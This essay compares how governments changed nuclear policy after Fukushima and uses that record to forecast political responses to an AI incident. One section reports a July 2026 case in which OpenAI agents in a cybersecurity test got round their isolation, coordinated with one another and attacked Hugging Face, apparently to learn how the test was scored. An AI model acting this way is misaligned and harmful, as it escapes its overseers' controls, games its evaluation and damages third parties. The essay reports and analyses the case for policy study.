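In Italy, where new nuclear plants were only planned, the challengers used a referendum for which Italy of Values, a small opposition party, had collected the signatures in 2010, before the accident. The main difficulty was turnout, because no referendum since 1995 had reached the required 50 percent. Fukushima helped, and so did the other questions on the ballot, about privatising water services and about a law that let Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi avoid court hearings. The government tried to prevent the vote by withdrawing its nuclear legislation, and Berlusconi admitted that the aim was to keep the nuclear option open until the public had calmed down. The highest appeal court let the vote go ahead. The 94 percent vote for repeal overstates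 the opposition, because many supporters of nuclear power stayed at home to keep turnout low, but it still represented roughly half of all registered voters.

### Did public opinion decide it?

Governments may simply have done what their voters wanted. Testing this means separating how many people opposed nuclear power from how many changed their minds.

The widest survey of the change in opinion is a WIN-Gallup poll from the month after the accident. Interviewers asked people what they thought of nuclear power now and what they had thought before the earthquake. Latré and colleagues analysed 23,331 people's answers from 41 countries, leaving out Japan, and found that support had fallen from 51 to 46.5 percent. The method is imperfect because people remember their old opinions badly, and the interviewers had just reminded them of the accident.

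Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, avoided the problem by using polls from before and after the accident. They wanted to re-test an earlier study of 42 countries, by Kim, Kim and Kim, which had relied on the WIN-Gallup data. They measured acceptance as follows:

acceptance = percent in favour ÷ (percent in favour + percent opposed)

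Acceptance is the share of people with an opinion who support nuclear power, so 0.5 means an even split. Across 23 countries, it fell by about 0.1 after the accident. In the 11 countries with suitable data on both accidents, those that reacted most strongly to Chernobyl also reacted most strongly to Fukushima (a correlation of 0.84). The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of what shaped the reaction to Fukushima was in place before 2011.

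These changes do not match the policies well. Support fell by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, but both went on building reactors. Belgium kept its phase-out although its balance of opinion moved by only 8 points, one of the smallest shifts among the 11 countries. Bauer and colleagues' analysis groups France and Germany together, along with Denmark and the United States, with an average fall of about 22 points. Italy and Britain do fit. Italy had the most negative reaction of the 11. The WIN-Gallup sample did not include Britain, but Latré and colleagues cite a comparison of British and Japanese surveys by Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, which found little or no change in Britain and a fall in Japan.

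The level of public support for nuclear power is a better explanation. Before the accident, 84 percent of Chinese respondents and 87 percent of South Koreans were in favour, so large majorities remained even after support fell. Opposition had long been stronger in Germany, Belgium and Italy than in Britain.

But measured support depends heavily on the question, and French politicians could find majorities both for nuclear power and for phasing it out. In one week of March 2011, a poll for EDF found that 42 percent supported the Greens' call to stop producing nuclear power, while a poll for the Greens found that 70 percent wanted to end it, most of them over 25 or 30 years. In December 2011, 58 percent of the French favoured nuclear power, while 56 percent in the same series of surveys preferred to phase it out gradually rather than replace old plants.

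Japan shows most clearly that majority opposition is not enough to end nuclear power. SGI Network's *Japan's Civil Society and its Fight against Nuclear Energy* cites a July 2013 newspaper poll in which 31 percent wanted an immediate phase-out and 54 percent a gradual one. In the summer of 2012, the largest rallies outside the prime minister's residence drew 200,000 people, according to *A New Wave Against the Rock*. The Liberal Democratic Party still won that year's election and kept nuclear power.

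*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2017) compares 12 established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013, using news agency reports, surveys, legislation and newspaper editorials. It suggests, as hypotheses for further research, that an accident is more likely to change policy when intense protest agrees with public opinion and is backed by major political allies, and that such protest is more likely where opponents can draw on an existing debate and existing organisations. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* (Thurner, Brouard and colleagues) reaches a compatible conclusion, that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to bring about anti-nuclear policy. Japan had both but lacked major political allies. France had a divided public, small protests and an ally, the Socialists, who wanted only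 part of what the Greens wanted.

### Dependence and institutions

There is a simpler explanation, which is that countries kept nuclear power if they needed it. The table sets it beside three institutional ones.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Main owners of the reactors | Elections to the lower house | Could citizens force a national vote? | Course after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
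| France | 74% | State | Single-member seats, two rounds | No | Kept nuclear power |
| Belgium | 51% | Private | Proportional | No | Kept its phase-out |
| Switzerland | 38% | Cantons and cities | Proportional | Yes | Gave up new plants |
| Japan | 29% | Private | Mostly single-member seats | No | Kept nuclear power |
| Germany | 23% | Mostly private | Proportional | No | Closed its reactors |
| United Kingdom | 16% | Mostly EDF | Single-member seats | No | Kept plans for new plants |
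| Italy | 0% | None operating | Proportional, with a bonus for the winner | Yes | Gave up new plants |

Dependence on nuclear power explains the outcomes in France and Italy, at the two ends of the range, but not in the countries between them. Britain had the smallest nuclear share of the six countries with reactors, yet it went on planning new ones. The explanation also fails across the thirty countries and territories that had reactors in 2011. Eight of them got less than 10 percent of their electricity from nuclear power (Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, the Netherlands, Pakistan and South Africa), and all eight continued. The four that chose to exit got between about 19 and 51 percent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because several of the eight were fast-growing economies at the start of a building programme, but their low dependence should have made exit easiest for them.

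Dependence on nuclear power did not clearly protect public support for it either. Kim and co-authors found that support fell slightly less where the nuclear share was higher. Latré and colleagues used the same poll with a better statistical model and found no such effect. People in countries that relied more on nuclear power liked it more both before and after the accident, but their support fell just as much. Bauer and colleagues found a smaller fall in countries that had any reactors, but no significant effect of the share. They fitted nine explanatory variables to 28 countries, so a few more cases could easily change this result.

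Dependence on nuclear power is more useful for explaining how much a country was willing to close, and when. Switzerland and Italy gave up plants they had planned but not built. Belgium, which got half its electricity from nuclear power, kept its closing dates in law but postponed them as they approached. France set a target ten years away and later dropped it. Germany had a smaller nuclear share than any of these countries except Italy, and only Germany shut working reactors immediately.

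State ownership gave French governments a reason to protect the industry, but it cannot be the general explanation, because Swiss cantons and cities owned most of their country's reactors and still could not save the planned replacements. Referendums mattered in Switzerland and Italy but played no part in Germany or Belgium. They also do not always favour opponents of nuclear power. Swiss voters refused in 2016 to set closing dates for reactors.

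Proportional representation fits the outcomes in these seven countries but not in five others. It let Green parties win seats with a modest share of the vote and made them possible partners in government, as in Germany and Belgium. But Finland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden also elect their parliaments proportionally, and they kept their reactors. Taiwan chose to exit even though it fills most of its seats from single-member districts. One of its two main parties already opposed nuclear power, and the president announced the closures two months before an election in which the rival candidate was promising to end nuclear power by 2025.

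## What does the pattern predict about reactions to an AI incident?

Most of the countries that turned against nuclear power after Fukushima had been arguing about it for decades. If AI policy works similarly, a government's response to an AI incident (a publicly known case of an AI system causing harm or acting outside its permitted bounds) will depend heavily on the existing political situation, much of which anyone can look up in advance.

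### Six conditions

The nuclear cases point to six conditions that make a reversal more likely. The table applies them to three governments as of early December 2026, with Germany in March 2011 for comparison.

| Condition | Germany, March 2011 | US federal government | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised challengers with a ready proposal | Yes: the 2002 phase-out law | Partly: a bill since September | Partly: existing oversight laws to build on | Weak: the argument is about how strict the rules should be |
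| Majority opinion | Yes | Yes for more regulation, unclear for a halt | Probably the same | Probably for regulation |
| Major party as ally | Yes: Social Democrats | Only the progressive wing of the Democrats | Democrats, for oversight | Centre-left and Greens, for regulation |
| Insider likely to defect | Yes: the chancellor | Company heads yes, president no | Company heads | Nobody of similar weight |
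| Election or referendum near | Yes: within two weeks | No: November 2028 | No: November 2028, when citizens can also force a vote | No: 2029 |
| Cost of stopping | Moderate | Very high | Very high | Low for development, higher for use |

American opinion looks favourable to the challengers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said too fast. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports a progressive group's poll in which 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. About 60 percent therefore already wanted it seven months before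 the summer's best-known incident.

Poll results depend on the wording and the sample, though. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Questions about speed and regulation also don't measure support for stopping AI development. In 2011, French majorities favoured both nuclear power and its gradual phase-out.

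The Greens could take votes from Angela Merkel because they were the party known for opposing nuclear power. No American party is similarly identified with AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party to handle it, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped. Although 67 percent disapprove of President Donald Trump on AI, he has no obvious rival to lose votes to over the issue.

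Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives, presented the challengers' new proposal on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

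Insiders have already defected, at least in part. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind soon agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts the whole sequence at nine hours. This looks a lot like the joint belief shift among German politicians in March 2011, except that the German defector ran the government, while the AI executives cannot pass laws. They also want less than the challengers do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said "pacing" did not mean stopping. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few large companies should not use an antitrust waiver to write the rules for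 everyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test in which the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for the evaluation group METR and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

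OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The main political events since then differ a good deal in how much they owe to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Role of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| July | Illinois enacts yearly audits of large AI developers | Merely preceded or coincided: bill already in progress |
| 27 July | EU delay of duties for high-risk AI takes effect | Merely preceded: proposed in November 2025 |
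| 28 July | 1,134 AI company employees ask for a way to slow AI | Probably sped it up |
| August | Fifteen states demand answers from OpenAI | Caused it |
| 12 September | Company heads call for a slower pace | Probably sped it up |
| 18 September | California's governor hastens an oversight law | Sped it up at most |
| 23 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sped it up |
| 19 September to 4 October | Trump announces an AI force; White House issues an order and an industry accord | Preceded them; any link is indirect |
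| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Caused it |

The lawsuit has the clearest link to the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after it happened (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. Even if Bonta wins, he will get an order against one company under existing state law. The August demand was an equally direct response (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), but it created no new rule either.

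The bill grew out of efforts that began before the July cyberattack. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) tied the proposal to "a string of AI-powered cyberattacks", of which the July one was the most prominent. But Sanders had already called for a moratorium on building data centres, and in June he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Campaigners had sought a ban on superintelligence since at least October 2025.

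The company heads' motives are harder to determine. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, covered the employees' letter a week after the disclosure, so planning for the letter may have begun before then. Amodei's essay came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and he wrote that he had changed his mind "over the last few months". The resignation probably triggered the essay, and the incident was probably one of several underlying causes.

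Trump's statements changed more than his policy did. On 19 September he called fears about AI a hoax and announced an "AI Force" in the same post (Earle 2026, *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’*). Ten days later the White House published an executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By 4 October the planned force had a new name and a leader, the director of national intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early November Reuters quoted Trump as not minding "guardrails", but Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders the United States opposed any robust regulation. He seems to have been responding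 to the September calls for a slowdown and the opponents of data centres, not to the July attack.

Someone using the checklist in July would have expected speeches, lawsuits and candidates' plans, but no federal halt. That is what happened, although the simpler rule that Congress rarely passes anything on AI would have led to the same prediction. Comparing governments is a slightly harder test of the checklist. California, where Democrats govern, went further against OpenAI than Washington did, while the EU let its delay take effect six days after the disclosure. OpenAI disclosed the attack less than four months before the midterm elections of 3 November. That timing should have raised the pressure on Congress, but the result was proposals and no law.

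### A forecast for the United States

The American equivalent of Germany's reversal would be a federal law that bans the development of some class of advanced AI models, or halts it for at least six months. Will such a law be in force by 21 July 2028, two years after the disclosure? Executive orders, voluntary agreements, state laws, and requirements to test, audit or report would not count.

The estimate starts from the share of nuclear countries that chose to exit nuclear power after Fukushima, which was 4 in 30, or 13 percent. Two of those four, Belgium and Germany, already had phase-out laws. Because the United States has nothing comparable for AI, excluding both countries gives a closer comparison of 2 in 28, or 7 percent (odds of 2 to 26).

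The checklist then moves the odds in both directions. Majority support for regulation, a drafted bill and the company heads' change of position might double them. The president's opposition, the cost of stopping and the lack of a federal election before the deadline might cut them to a third. That gives

(2 ÷ 26) × 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.051, or a probability of about 5 percent.

The forecast, with 95 percent confidence, is that no such law will be in force. The reduction is large because Trump holds the veto until January 2029, and overriding it takes two thirds of both chambers. The best-known nuclear accidents also give no reason to expect one, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all kept nuclear power after theirs.

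The multipliers are judgements, and other reasonable values would change the estimate a lot. Quadrupling the odds and then halving them gives 13 percent, while raising them by half and dividing by six gives 2 percent. The base rate is just as uncertain. With 2 exits in 28 countries, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 24 percent, and it assumes the countries decided independently, when they were reacting to the same accident and to each other.

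The predicted direction is more robust than the percentage. Moving one country into the exit group raises the figure from 7 percent to 11, and moving one out lowers it to 4, but neither changes the order of the cases. Germany met nearly every condition and went furthest, while Japan met fewer and kept its policy, in line with Bernardi and co-authors' hypothesis. However, the checklist comes from the same accident, so only new incidents, not its fit with these cases, can provide evidence for it.

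### Would a second incident do more?

Sweden reacted strongly to the first major nuclear accident, and its reaction to the second was less lasting. The Swedish Centre Party had been campaigning against nuclear power for years when a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The party's leader had resigned as prime minister over the issue the previous autumn, and an election was due in September. Within about a week of the accident, the Social Democrats, the largest party, dropped their opposition to a referendum.

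Sweden's vote in March 1980 offered three options, none of which kept nuclear power permanently. The most popular, with 39.1 percent, was to finish and use all twelve planned reactors and then phase them out. A phase-out within ten years got 38.7 percent. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out. The number of working reactors doubled from six at the time of the vote to twelve by 1985.

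The Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread fallout over Sweden. In 1988 parliament decided to close two reactors early, in 1995 and 1996. But industry and trade unions worried about electricity prices, and in 1991 the Social Democrats agreed with two other parties to drop those dates. Two reactors closed, in 1999 and 2005, but Sweden abandoned the 2010 deadline, and in 2010 parliament voted to allow replacements.

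In Germany, by contrast, Chernobyl turned the Social Democrats against nuclear power and Fukushima turned the Christian Democrats. A second accident seems to affect policy most when it changes the position of a party that the first did not, and Sweden saw no such lasting change after 1986. This suggests that the effect of another AI incident on US federal policy would depend largely on how Republicans react. Some are already uneasy about AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attended the same September conference on AI as Sanders.

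### The argument about warning shots

People who worry about AI often speak of "warning shots", incidents that reveal a danger while there is still time to act. Some expect these incidents to bring strong rules, because a visible failure can increase support for a bill that has already been written. For example, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten American drug regulation was in trouble in Congress until July 1962, when the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad. President Kennedy signed a version in October. On this view, the existence of the superintelligence bill matters more than its present chances of passing. Potential 2028 presidential candidates have also been rushing to release AI plans.

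Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to advanced AI development, doubts that warning shots will change much. In a 2022 essay, he pointed out that Covid-19 killed millions, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares argued that governments that failed to do this would be unlikely to restrict AI, which is harder because it has powerful commercial interests behind it, whereas governments themselves fund much of the gain-of-function research.

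Covid-19 is an imperfect comparison because scientists and governments still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, whereas nobody disputes whose agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States did order a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but only in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began. Still, the nuclear record mostly supports Soares's view, since most countries carried on with nuclear power after Fukushima.

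In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the July attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If she is right, the second accident that converts the remaining party in this pattern may not come as another warning.

### Where reactors and AI models differ

Germany had 17 reactors at known addresses, each with a licence that the state could withdraw. An AI model is a set of files that can be copied. A company can shut down a model it controls, as OpenAI did after the attack when it deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and no government can be sure that every copy has been shut down.

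The causes of AI incidents are also easier to dispute than those of Fukushima, where the physical sequence was clear even if people disagreed about the blame. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine what drives agents to misbehave and how training produced it. METR's own inquiry could not settle that. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the investigators had only seven questions to answer, could not query the main model and had to let OpenAI redact the text. One reader put much of the blame on the test, because many of its tasks were impossible. Developers will probably prefer that explanation, since it calls for a better test, while a dangerous model might justify a halt. French officials similarly treated Fukushima as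 a reason to strengthen plants and keep them running.

Finally, a country can close its own reactors whatever its neighbours do, but a country without leading AI developers can ban only particular uses of AI and cannot stop development elsewhere. The EU amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban has applied since 2 December. The EU has no such power over what American or Chinese companies train at home. The US government could halt the American companies but not the Chinese ones, which is one of Trump's main arguments against slowing down. The EU would therefore lose little by stopping AI development within its borders, but most of the development it might want to prevent takes place elsewhere.
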